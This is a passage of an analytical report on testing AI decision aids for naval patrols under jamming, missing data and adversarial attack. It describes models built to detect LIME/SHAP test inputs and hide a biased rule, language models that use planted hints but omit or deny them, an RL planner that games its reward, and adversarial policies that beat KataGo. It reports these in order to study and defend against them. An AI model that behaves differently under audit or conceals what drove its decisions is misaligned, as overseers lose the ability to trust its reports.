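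Li and colleagues take this shape as a sign that a model fails once it has lost some critical amount of information, but repetition in the briefings could produce a similar shape. Suppose each fact appears in two sentences of a briefing. If a tester deletes 40 per cent of the sentences at random, both copies of a fact disappear about 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so about 84 per cent of the facts survive. With 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the sentences deleted, the survival rates are about 96, 84 and 64 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 98, 88 and 62 per cent of its original score at those levels.

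The match may be a coincidence, since real briefings repeat some facts and not others. Even so, it makes a steep fall weak evidence of a breaking point in the model. A tester could check by rewriting the briefings so that each fact appears only once. If the fall still came between 40 and 60 per cent, repetition would not be the cause.

### The judges and the deletions

The three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the nine models tested, so each marked its own plans. Claude Opus 4.6 finished 0.05 ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, which came second with 0.79. Marking its own plans 0.15 too generously would be enough to explain that lead. The falls in score are more trustworthy than the ranking, because the same judges marked both sets of plans and a constant bias of this kind would not explain the fall from 0.84 to 0.48.

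Li and colleagues checked AI judges against human experts on 27 of the scenarios. Using a checklist written by experts in military law, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro each agreed with the humans on 25 of the 27. Because the sample is small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 76 to 99 per cent. The published check covered only whether a plan broke the law of war, so it doesn't show whether experienced officers would score the plans' quality much as the AI judges did.

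Random deletion is also unlike most real losses of information. Deleting 40 per cent of the sentences at random usually leaves something on every subject, but when boat 4's link fails, the aid loses everything that boat would have reported. An opponent who could delete only one sentence might choose an important one, such as the one about the hospital.

Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026, and developers have since released stronger models. These may cope better with missing information, but higher scores on complete briefings wouldn't prove that they do.

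### Running a model without the link

The best models in the test are hosted in distant data centres, so a jammed satellite link can cut users off from the adviser as well as the data. One solution is to run a smaller model on a local computer. Engineers often compress such models by quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely, for example as a 4-bit number with 16 possible values instead of a 16-bit number with 65,536. This reduces the memory needed for a model with four billion parameters from about 8 gigabytes to about 2.

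Li and colleagues ran three small models on a gaming laptop with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory:

| Model | Score, 16 bits → 4 bits | Legal compliance | Average time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22 → 0.12 | 35% → 12% | 28.5 s → 18.4 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19 → 0.15 | 38.5% → 14.5% | 31.2 s → 20.3 s |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17 → 0.10 | 31% → 7.5% | 26.8 s → 17.1 s |

Legal compliance is how often a model respected the law of war when the scenario tested it. Compression reduced compliance more sharply than it reduced plan quality. Llama-3.2-3B kept more than half of its plan-quality score but only a quarter of its compliance. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92 per cent of the time.

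Even so, most of the loss came from using a small model. Switching from Claude Opus 4.6 to an uncompressed Phi-3 Mini lost 0.62, and compressing Phi-3 Mini to 4 bits lost another 0.10. Even before compression, all three small models were too poor to advise officers.

A buyer would usually have to choose between a small uncompressed model and a larger compressed one that fits on the same hardware. A model with 20 billion parameters needs about 10 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it would fit on the same laptop as an uncompressed model with four billion. Li and colleagues did not test whether the larger, compressed model would give better advice. A shore station might also have room for a server that could run Qwen3.5-397B, which would need about 200 gigabytes at 4 bits. That model scored 0.69 when run remotely, but Li and colleagues did not compress it.

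Li and colleagues also set a limit of five seconds per plan, which the compressed models met in less than 15 per cent of scenarios. Missing that limit matters when shooting down a missile, but a twenty-second wait makes little difference to the patrol, where an inspection takes two hours.

The tests examined model compression and missing information separately, but a failed link may cut an officer off from the large model and incoming reports at the same time. The officer then has to rely on a small local model with incomplete information. Tests of local models should therefore include the data gaps that a failed link would cause.

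Armed forces are looking for other ways to manage without the cloud. *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (Tucker, 2026) reports on the US Marines' interest in such networks. The software company Ditto claims it can build them from whatever connections a customer has.

### Fast plans from clean data

The US Air Force has published much better results for AI planning tools than Li and colleagues did. In 2025 it held three experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the first, average decision-making time fell sevenfold, according to Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* (2026).

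In DASH 2, teams of developers had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people did without them, and were about as accurate as people. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour, or some 300 per problem, far more than an officer could check. In one case, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and Henley writes that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

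An Air Force general was more cautious with reporters. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. His remarks and Henley's claim of equal accuracy could both be true if the people also made many mistakes.

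AI advisers coped well in DASH 3, in September 2025. According to the official account, DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, people took around 19 minutes to produce options, and only 48 per cent of those were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 per cent.

The 97 per cent is the best score among seven teams' tools, and picking the top score afterwards tends to overstate how accurate that tool is. If seven equally good tools were each right 80 per cent of the time and each produced 20 plans, the best score would average about 91 per cent through luck alone. The official account does not give the number of plans behind the 97 per cent, so readers can't tell how much luck could have contributed.

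Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately stressed the human planners and given them unfamiliar problems. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The planners and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the text for its software. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that could be carried out.

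None of these accounts describes cut links, late reports or false data. The organisers of DASH 3 added weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 per cent therefore shows what a tool can do with data people carefully prepared for it. To test the tool on bad data, the Air Force could give it the original spreadsheets, then copies with some entries missing, and finally copies with some entries changed.

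Later events have concentrated on speed and teamwork. After a larger experiment in May 2026, Ohlund said that the first results again showed faster decisions but that analysis was continuing (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). At another two-week event, government-owned software let competing companies' tools run in one test environment, according to Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. This could make tests with bad data much easier, because organisers might be able to delay or change messages in one place and give every tool the same faults.

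### A planner on one computer

The US Army's AGAMOTTO is a prototype planning aid for leaders of small units that runs on a single computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. Corbett (2026) describes two modes in *AGAMOTTO*. In the first, a squad leader draws a route on a map and watches a simulated squad follow it. This mode worked, although the simulated soldiers can't take cover in buildings or send scouts ahead. In the second, the software uses reinforcement learning to look for a good plan, earning points for what its simulated squad does.

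The second mode has not worked yet. Corbett set a squad of about ten soldiers against an enemy squad in a model of a training village in California, and trained the software in five ways. Each run took 2.6 to 3.8 hours, within his six-hour limit, but none reached the ratio of enemy losses to surviving friendly soldiers that he counted as success. He thinks the software settled too early on plans that were good but not the best.

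The scoring may have encouraged this. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points plus 0.45 for each soldier, or about 9.5 in total. Each decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points, so edging forward for all 5,000 steps could earn 10. Three of the five versions averaged between 7.75 and 8.66 points without killing or losing any soldiers. Since approaching the enemy was the only other way to earn points from the mission, the software had probably learned to creep forward without fighting.

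Because AGAMOTTO runs locally, it could keep working if a distant data centre were lost. But Corbett gave it the enemy's expected position and did not test what happens when that position is wrong. If a late report puts the enemy in another street, the leader may need to start another training run of two and a half hours or more. Starting the search from the leader's own plan might shorten the search. Corbett proposes this as a next step but has not tested it.

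### Vehicles that guess what they missed

Researchers have tested lost messages more directly with groups of simulated robots. In one method, each robot predicts what its teammates would have reported. Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, trained the predictor to give more weight to moments when the robots did something especially useful, and compared it with an older one that weighted every moment equally. The new predictor helped most when fewer than 40 per cent of messages got through. In tasks where the older predictor's performance collapsed, the new one earned average rewards more than 20 per cent higher, with much less variation. In easier tasks, the two did about equally well.

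The robot's control software receives the prediction as though it were a real report. That may be fine for a robot that has to keep moving, but it would be dangerous on the patrol officer's screen, where a guess about boat 4 would look like a sighting. A decision aid that fills gaps with predictions should mark which positions are guesses and show how old the last real report is.

A simpler fallback is to continue with the last plan, as the robots in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) do when messages stop. In 50 tests with four robots at each level of message loss, the success rate fell smoothly as losses grew. In the illustrated run with messages cut off 95 per cent of the time, only one robot finished. *AC-MASAC* (2026) reports that a simulated drone swarm stayed coordinated when 10 to 20 per cent of messages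 were lost, but describes this result only in words.

The strangest result, taken literally, would mean that jamming helps. It comes from *UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026), a preprint by an employee of a software company. Jiang simulated 25 drones trying to reach a target guarded by air defences. The best learned method completed 35 per cent of its missions with no added message loss and 62 per cent when 75 per cent of the links failed at each step.

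Chance is a more likely explanation for at least part of the rise. Jiang trained the method five times with different random seeds, and the success rates varied so much that each average is uncertain by about 12 to 14 percentage points. Communication may also have mattered little, since every drone always knew where the target was. A simple rule, which steered drones towards the target and away from threats and each other, succeeded every time at every level of loss. Any test of learned software should include a simple rule like this one for comparison, because without it the method's 62 per cent success rate under heavy jamming might have looked impressive.

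### Comparing the results

These studies use similar percentages for very different things:

| Study | What was missing | What was measured |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Random sentences from a briefing | Quality of plans, marked by AI |
| DASH | Nothing reported | Speed, and share of plans judged valid |
| Corbett | Nothing | Points, enemy losses and friendly losses |
| Kafadar and colleagues | Teammates' observations, at random moments | Reward in simple simulated tasks |
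| Jiang | Links between drones, at random moments | Share of missions completed |

The robots' smooth decline doesn't contradict the steep fall in the language models' scores, because Li and colleagues deleted sentences permanently, while a lost link in Jiang's simulation had a fresh chance of working at the next step. If each message has a 40 per cent chance of being lost, independently of the others, a robot will wait 1.7 steps on average for one to get through. At 75 per cent, the average wait is still only four steps. The robots' results therefore provide little evidence about a jammer that stays on for half an hour.

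In the studies that removed information, small losses did little harm. Claude Opus 4.6 performed almost as well with 20 per cent of its briefing missing, and the drone swarm stayed together at similar rates of message loss. The results also suggest that performance under heavier losses depends greatly on what the system falls back on, such as the last plan, a prediction, a simple rule or a comparison of troop numbers. Designers can choose a robot's fallback in advance, but they may discover a language model's only by testing it.

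There is much less evidence that contradictory information does more harm than missing information, because only Li and colleagues tested both. The robot studies removed messages but did not falsify them. A tester could check the finding by running the same 200 simulated patrols in two sets, one with boat 2 silent and one with it reporting false positions. Testing a large remote model, a small local one, a simple rule and an officer without any aid on both sets would let the tester compare all four directly.

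## Can a test show that explanations hold up and help the user?

Bad advice does less harm if the officer can tell which recommendations to reject. Designers add explanations for this purpose, but an explanation can be true and still not help, or sound helpful and be false. A tester therefore needs to check three properties separately:

| Property | What the tester wants to know | Test |
|---|---|---|
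| Fidelity | Did the stated reason really drive the recommendation? | Remove the input that the explanation cites and see whether the recommendation changes |
| Stability | Does the explanation survive small errors in the data? | Corrupt the data slightly and see whether the explanation changes when the recommendation doesn't |
| Usefulness | Do officers make better decisions with it? | Compare how often they reject bad advice and good advice, with and without explanations |

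### Fidelity

Suppose the aid ranks vessel 12 first and gives the reason "boat 5 saw it leave the shipping lane". The tester deletes boat 5's report and runs the aid again. If vessel 12 drops down the list, the report affected the ranking. If it stays first, the explanation may be false.

An explanation may also be true but incomplete. If vessel 12 had switched off its transponder as well, and either fact was enough to rank it first, deleting only one of them would not change its rank. The tester can catch this by recording the vessel's score as well as its rank, and by removing inputs in pairs (45 pairs for ten inputs).

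An explanation can also fail by leaving out an input that mattered. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes instructions that warn language models against giving false reasons and omitting real ones. Removing the cited input detects only false reasons. The tester has to change inputs that aren't in the explanation, such as the vessel's length, to find omissions.

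The altered data should look real. Deleting a boat's report is realistic because reports often go missing on the patrol. But a vessel with no length might be unlike anything in the training records, and the aid might react to that oddity. Giving vessel 12 the length of another real vessel of the same type avoids this problem.

### Explanations built to deceive

Many AI models produce no reasons of their own, so engineers use separate software to work them out. Two popular tools are LIME and SHAP. LIME takes one case, makes many altered copies of it, runs the model on each copy and fits a simple formula to the results. It looks for the formula g that makes this total as small as possible:

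Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for an altered copy x′, and g(x′) is the simple formula's output for the same copy. The weight π(x′) is larger for copies that closely resemble the original case, and Ω(g) penalizes complicated formulas. If g is a weighted sum of speed, length and distance from port, the weights in that sum are the explanation. SHAP works similarly, but it takes its weighting from game theory and makes its copies by replacing some inputs with typical values.

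LIME learns from altered copies of a case, but many of them are unrealistic, such as a loaded tanker doing 45 knots. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this weakness. They built models that made decisions purely by race or sex, then wrapped each one in a program that could recognise altered copies. The wrapped model applied the biased rule to real cases and a harmless rule to the copies, so LIME described the harmless rule.

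One of the three datasets held the records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, whom the biased model labelled high-risk or low-risk by race alone. LIME ranked the harmless input as the most important one for every defendant in the test set. The trick worked less often on SHAP, succeeding for 84 per cent of the defendants with one harmless input and 67 per cent with two. Across the three datasets, the versions of the model built to fool SHAP also reproduced only 75 to 91 per cent of the biased decisions, while those built to fool LIME reproduced them all.

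Models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so running both tools gives some protection, although some models designed to fool SHAP also fooled LIME. Later work, such as *SHLIME* (2025), has looked for ways to defend against this attack.

In this scenario, the supplier is the deceiver, not the smuggler. Slack and colleagues imagined a company hiding a biased model from customers and regulators. A supplier could similarly hide that its aid ranks vessels by flag alone. A navy could check for this by changing only the flag in real records, a change realistic enough that the aid would struggle to recognise it as a test. Jamming would probably make the trick less effective. If the aid fills gaps with typical values, the record of a real patrol with missing reports would look much like one of SHAP's copies, and the wrapped model might apply its harmless rule to real vessels.

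LIME can also mislead when nobody has designed the model to deceive. It explains a prediction by testing the model on altered inputs, and some of these may be unrealistic, such as a tanker moving at 45 knots. If the model behaves strangely on those inputs, the explanation would partly describe that behavior.

### Do language models give their real reasons?

A language model can write out its reasons in plain words, but those reasons are hard to check. Researchers often test them by planting a hint that suggests a particular answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the models' answers shifted significantly towards the suggested answer, but their written reasoning did not mention the hint. In some later experiments, models used a hint in their answers but denied seeing any.

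For the patrol, the hint could be a line in the briefing such as "the last watch had doubts about vessel 12". Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester should run each version of the briefing several times. If the model picks vessel 12 in 2 of 20 runs without the line and in 14 of 20 with it, the hint accounts for about 12 of the 14 picks. If only three of the 14 explanations mention the last watch, at least about nine left out the hint that changed the decision.

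A spoofed report works much like a planted hint. If a false position from boat 6 changes the decision, but the model's explanation mentions only the vessel's speed and type, the officer has no reason to check boat 6.

Li and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning improved answers slightly, but that is not evidence that the reasons a model gives are honest. Telling a model to give its true reasons is easy, but the tester would have to repeat the hint test to find out whether it worked.

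### Stability

A tester could check stability by moving every reported position by up to 50 metres, which is within ordinary radar error, and repeating this 200 times. Suppose vessel 12 stays first in 180 of the 200 runs, but the main reason stays the same in only 120 of those and switches from "left the shipping lane" to "close to the harbour" in the other 60. An officer who saw the reason change from minute to minute would probably stop reading it.

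Slack and colleagues cite earlier research in which small changes to the input greatly altered some tools' explanations while the model's prediction stayed the same. LIME also draws its altered copies of the input at random, so its explanation can vary even when the data are identical. The tester should therefore run it several times on the same data before changing the data, to see how much of the variation comes from the tool.

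A changing explanation isn't always wrong. If leaving the lane adds 31 points to a vessel's score and being near the harbour adds 30, a small error can legitimately reverse their order. Showing both reasons would fix that. An explanation can also be stable because it is empty, such as "Vessel 12 looks suspicious", which would never change whatever happened to the data.

### An invented trial

Testing whether explanations help the user requires people. Suppose officers receive 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong because of spoofed reports. The outcome is good when an officer accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one.

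| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 80 | 8 | 16 |
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 64 |
| Good outcomes, out of 100 | 80 | 76 |

With explanations, the officers catch four more errors but reject eight more good recommendations, so they have fewer good outcomes overall. A supplier could still truthfully say that explanations raised the share of errors caught from 40 to 60 per cent. But an officer who accepted everything without reading it would also have had 80 good outcomes.

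Psychologists have a measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), of how well people tell good advice from bad:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Without explanations, d′ is z(0.9) − z(0.6), or 1.03. With them, it is z(0.8) − z(0.4), or 1.09. The officers were hardly any better at telling bad advice from good, and had mostly become more suspicious of all advice.

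More suspicion can still help. The version with explanations is better if letting a smuggler through is more than twice as bad as rejecting a good recommendation, or if spoofing is common enough. If 50 of the 100 recommendations were wrong and the officers rejected the same shares of right and wrong recommendations as before, they would have 65 good outcomes without explanations and 70 with them. The two versions do equally well when a third of the recommendations are wrong. If testers publish both rejection rates, readers can redo this calculation for their own conditions.

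The trial is also too small. With only 20 wrong recommendations, the difference between 8 and 12 could easily be luck. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 60 per cent, the tester would need about 95 wrong recommendations per version. If one in five is wrong, that takes 475 recommendations per version, or 950 in all. If a handful of officers judged them all, the tester would need more, because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar.

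### What happened when people used explanations

In 2016, DARPA launched its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), the programme aimed to make models easier to explain while keeping them accurate, and to study how to present explanations so that people understood them.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes how one of the programme's teams tested explanations on players of the video game StarCraft II. The team recorded how players performed alone, with an AI helper, and with the helper after receiving explanations. Players could choose when to use the helper, so they had a reason to learn its weaknesses. People get better with practice, which can look like a benefit of the explanations in a before-and-after comparison. Giving half the players explanations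 from the start would separate the two effects.

Measuring performance is much better than asking people whether they liked the explanations. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used an assistant that taught chess concepts and concluded that most explanations make users more satisfied, whether or not the explanations are good or even correct. Yet many evaluations rely on satisfaction and trust questionnaires, according to reviews cited in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025). A tester can check such ratings by including a placebo explanation, such as "vessel 12 is first because it has the highest score". If officers rate the placebo as highly as the real explanation, the ratings can't be used to judge the real one.

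#### Choosing an uncrewed vehicle

The experiments closest to the patrol come from the University of Western Australia. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions. They had up to 25 seconds on each to choose between two uncrewed vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel and how easily an enemy could detect the vehicle. A decision aid recommended one of the vehicles, but it was wrong a quarter of the time because it had overlooked a factor such as rain or miscalculated its effect.

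For half the missions, the students also saw how the aid had calculated each score. With this fuller explanation, the share of correct decisions rose from about 82.5 to 86.5 per cent, and d′ rose too. The students accepted 91 per cent of the good advice with it and 86 per cent without it, but they rejected almost the same share of the bad advice, 73 per cent with it and 72 per cent without it.

This is surprising, because the errors were visible. When the aid failed to account for rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the aid's graph. If jamming blocked a patrol's report, the error would be harder to spot, because the report would be missing from the officer's map too.

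The pattern seems robust. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six experiments with this task and found that fuller explanations helped people accept good advice but did not significantly help them reject bad advice. The fuller explanations also made people quicker and more inclined to agree with the aid.

The same paper tested whether people would read explanations more carefully if they had to ask for them. In two new experiments, students requested the fuller explanation on about 41 per cent of missions, and 33 of the 161 never did. They asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more money. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate.

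Whether explanations help also depends on how reliable the aid is. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people an aid that was reliable on either 65 or 90 per cent of missions. Fuller explanations stopped people from rejecting the less reliable aid's good advice, but did not stop them from accepting the more reliable aid's mistakes. An aid that works well for months and then receives spoofed data would resemble the more reliable aid, so its users may be the least prepared to catch its errors.

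#### Pricing used cars

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found much the same with a different task. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable and gave them advice from a language model that was right 75 per cent of the time. People accepted 74.6 per cent of the good advice with explanations and 69.9 per cent without. They rejected 37.7 per cent of the bad advice with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

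The explanations raised the share of correct decisions, but only because people agreed more often with a model that was usually right. The four groups, which were each shown different information, made between 62 and 67 per cent of their decisions correctly. They would have reached 75 per cent by always agreeing with the model. If spoofing had made the model wrong most of the time, the same tendency to agree would have made their decisions worse.

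#### Showing the aid's confidence

Designers can also show how confident the aid is. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, half of the students saw each recommendation labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and knew that these meant 90 and 60 per cent. They used the labels, rejecting 74 per cent of bad advice labelled "somewhat confident" and 64 per cent of bad advice labelled "highly confident". But they also rejected more good advice when it had the lower label, and overall they did no better than students who saw no labels.

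Part of the explanation is that the aid was right 60 per cent of the time even with the lower label, so rejecting its advice because of the label alone would usually have been a mistake. People could use the label only to decide which advice to check more closely. *Engaging with AI* (2025), however, found that showing the AI's confidence significantly improved people's judgement of when to rely on it, while written explanations made little difference. Neither result shows what would happen under spoofing, when a clean counterfeit signal could make the aid highly confident and wrong.

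#### Would officers do better?

Students and car buyers may be poor stand-ins for officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target-identification task, followed by advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were better than 702 similar members of the public in nine countries at judging when to rely on the algorithm. But the cadets were volunteers, who may have been more interested in AI than other cadets. The experiment also tested advice rather than explanations, so it doesn't show whether cadets would use explanations to catch errors.

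*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reveals information in stages to separate the effect of an AI's prediction from that of its explanation. A trial with officers could do the same. The officer would first choose a vessel alone, then see the recommendation, then the explanation, and could change the choice each time. The tester could then see whether the recommendation or the explanation changed the officer's choice, and whether the change improved it.

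### True to the model, wrong about the sea

An explanation can pass the tests of fidelity and stability and still mislead. Suppose a counterfeit navigation signal shifts boat 6's reported position three miles east, so that a trawler in the shipping lane appears to have left the lane. The aid ranks the trawler first and gives this departure as the reason. Deleting boat 6's report changes the ranking, so the explanation is faithful. Moving the positions by 50 metres changes nothing, so the explanation is stable. Although the aid processed its data correctly, its explanation is false because the trawler never left the lane.

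A clear, faithful explanation could even do harm here, by making the officer more confident in a false report. To catch the error, the officer needs to know about the data as well as the model:

| Added to the display | Example | What the officer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Age | "Last report 38 minutes ago" | Allow for the vessel having moved |
| Source | "Boat 6 only, using satellite navigation" | Ask boat 6 to check its position by radar |
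| Agreement | "Boat 7 places it three miles further west" | Find out which boat is wrong before sending the ship |

There are limited signs that looking at the evidence behind an AI's advice makes people more careful. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used this evidence felt less reliant on the AI, while people who used its explanations felt more reliant on it. But the link with explanations was weak, accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation between people, and people who already distrusted the AI may simply have been more likely to check the evidence.

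Showing whether assessments agree is the riskiest of the three additions. Mishra and colleagues showed some people two extra assessments of each car, one based on photographs and one on specifications. They chose the cars so that the model's overall advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was correct, but people treated it as confirmation. When the assessments agreed, people who saw them rejected 25.0 per cent of the bad advice, compared with 37.5 per cent for people who did not. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

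The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the experiment included only eight cars for which the assessments agreed and the advice was wrong. Even so, if one counterfeit signal shifts the reports from boats 2 and 7 in the same way, a display that shows "confirmed by two boats" would make the error harder to catch. The display should at least add "both using satellite navigation", so that the officer knows the reports could share a fault.

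Users may need a plainer warning when assessments disagree. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict and telling users what the conflict means for reliability, but they have not tested either idea. If tests had produced such a figure, the warning on the patrol might read "when boats disagree by this much, the aid is wrong about half the time".

These experiments did not test displays of a report's age or source. A tester could give officers the same spoofed patrols with four displays: the recommendation alone, the recommendation with a reason, those two with each report's age and source, and all of these with a warning about disagreement. The test should also include patrols with good data, because a display that constantly warns of old reports could lead officers to reject good advice.

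### Review after the event

Supporters of explanations can reply that these experiments measured the wrong benefit. A student with 25 seconds to decide may gain little from an explanation, but an investigator who has a week, and may by then know where the vessels really were, could gain a great deal. If the explanations for 12 of the aid's last 15 mistakes cite boat 6, that points to a faulty or spoofed receiver, even though no single officer could have noticed the pattern. This alone might make explanations worth recording, even if officers never saw them.

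The experiments on reliance don't refute this argument, because none of them tested investigators. Slack and colleagues also describe helping experts detect a model's biases as one of the main uses of tools such as LIME, and that work is slow. But their attack was designed to defeat this kind of review. They also cite the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who argues that such explanations can never definitively prove or disprove that a model is unfair. Fidelity therefore matters even more in a review than while the aid is in use. If the aid acted on boat 6's report but its recorded explanation gives the vessel's speed as the reason, investigators could spend the week on the wrong fault.

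Investigators also need the data behind a decision, not just the stored explanation. If they have the exact model, its settings and every report with its time of arrival, they can rerun the decision, delete boat 6's report and see what changes. They can also generate new explanations with better tools. The shore station and the boats should each keep separate records, because the link may be down during the events investigators most want to study. The records should include what was on the officer's screen, since a rerun can show why the aid chose a vessel but not what the officer knew.

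To test whether explanations help investigators review failures, a tester could give them the records of 40 failed patrols with known causes, such as a spoofed boat, a late report or mislabelled training data. Half of the investigators would also receive the aid's explanations. The tester would measure how many causes each group identified correctly, how long they took, and how often a false explanation led investigators to blame the wrong boat.

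## Can a test stand in for a thinking opponent?

Suppose 1 per cent of the patterns a jammer could produce make the patrol's aid fail. A tester who tries 100 patterns at random has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.99^100), and over many such tests the estimated failure rate will average 1 per cent. But a smuggler who finds one of those patterns can make the aid fail every night by reusing it.

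More random runs won't fix this. Ten thousand of them would only give a more precise estimate of 1 per cent. If f(x) is how often the aid fails under pattern x, and p(x) is how often that pattern comes up in the test, the tester and the smuggler care about different quantities:

Average failure rate = Σ p(x) f(x)

Worst-case failure rate = max f(x)

The maximum covers only the patterns the opponent can produce, so the tester has to state the opponent's limits. For example, a smuggler with one 10-watt jammer can't produce all the patterns a warship can.

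*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) argues that validating a model only under normal conditions provides no evidence of how it behaves once an adversary is active. That goes slightly too far, since an aid that can't find a smuggler under normal conditions is unlikely to find one when the aid is under attack. But good average results, even superhuman ones, are weak evidence of how an aid will perform under attack.

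### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. These attackers played against a frozen copy of KataGo. They had access to its neural network's output for any position, but not to the network's internal workings.

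One attacking program learned to trick the Go program KataGo into ending the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and it took 0.13 per cent as much computing to train as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from ending games too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games that followed.

The researchers then trained another attacker against the repaired version. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched 10 million positions, which can take more than an hour per move, the attacker still won 36 games out of 50.

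The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. Yet when playing against it, KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the attacker captured its ring of stones.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these flaws. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so it rarely met an opponent who would try something this odd. A decision aid that is trained only on smugglers its developers imagined could have the same gap.

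### Repairs that did not last

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. The first was to train KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The second was to build a new Go program on a transformer, a different kind of neural network.

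| Program | Games won by an old attack | Games won by a retrained or new attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0 of 50 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 92% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Under 5% | 81% |
| Transformer program | 2.5% | 78% |

The programs searched further in some of these games than in others, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. Every program coped well with the old attack but lost often to an attacker trained against it. The attacker that won 81 per cent of its games needed less than 5 per cent of the computing that had gone into the program it beat.

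The defences did make attacks harder. That same attacker won only 4 per cent of games when the program searched 4,096 positions per move, and further training stopped helping. But a different attacker, trained with about a quarter as much computing as the program, won 42 per cent even when the program searched 65,536 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues also found that, over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust program, though nobody has shown this for Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another two-player contest. Programs that had trained against other players were mostly harder to exploit than one that had trained alone, but a dedicated attacker eventually won more than half its games against all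 of them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But in some ways Go should be easier to defend than a stretch of coast, because the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and an attacker can only place a stone or pass. The experiments show that an excellent average score can't rule out a comparable flaw in the patrol's aid, though they don't show that the aid has one.

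### Kinds of red team

The difficulty of a red team's test depends largely on what the team knows, how much time it has, and whether it may change its attack after seeing the defence.

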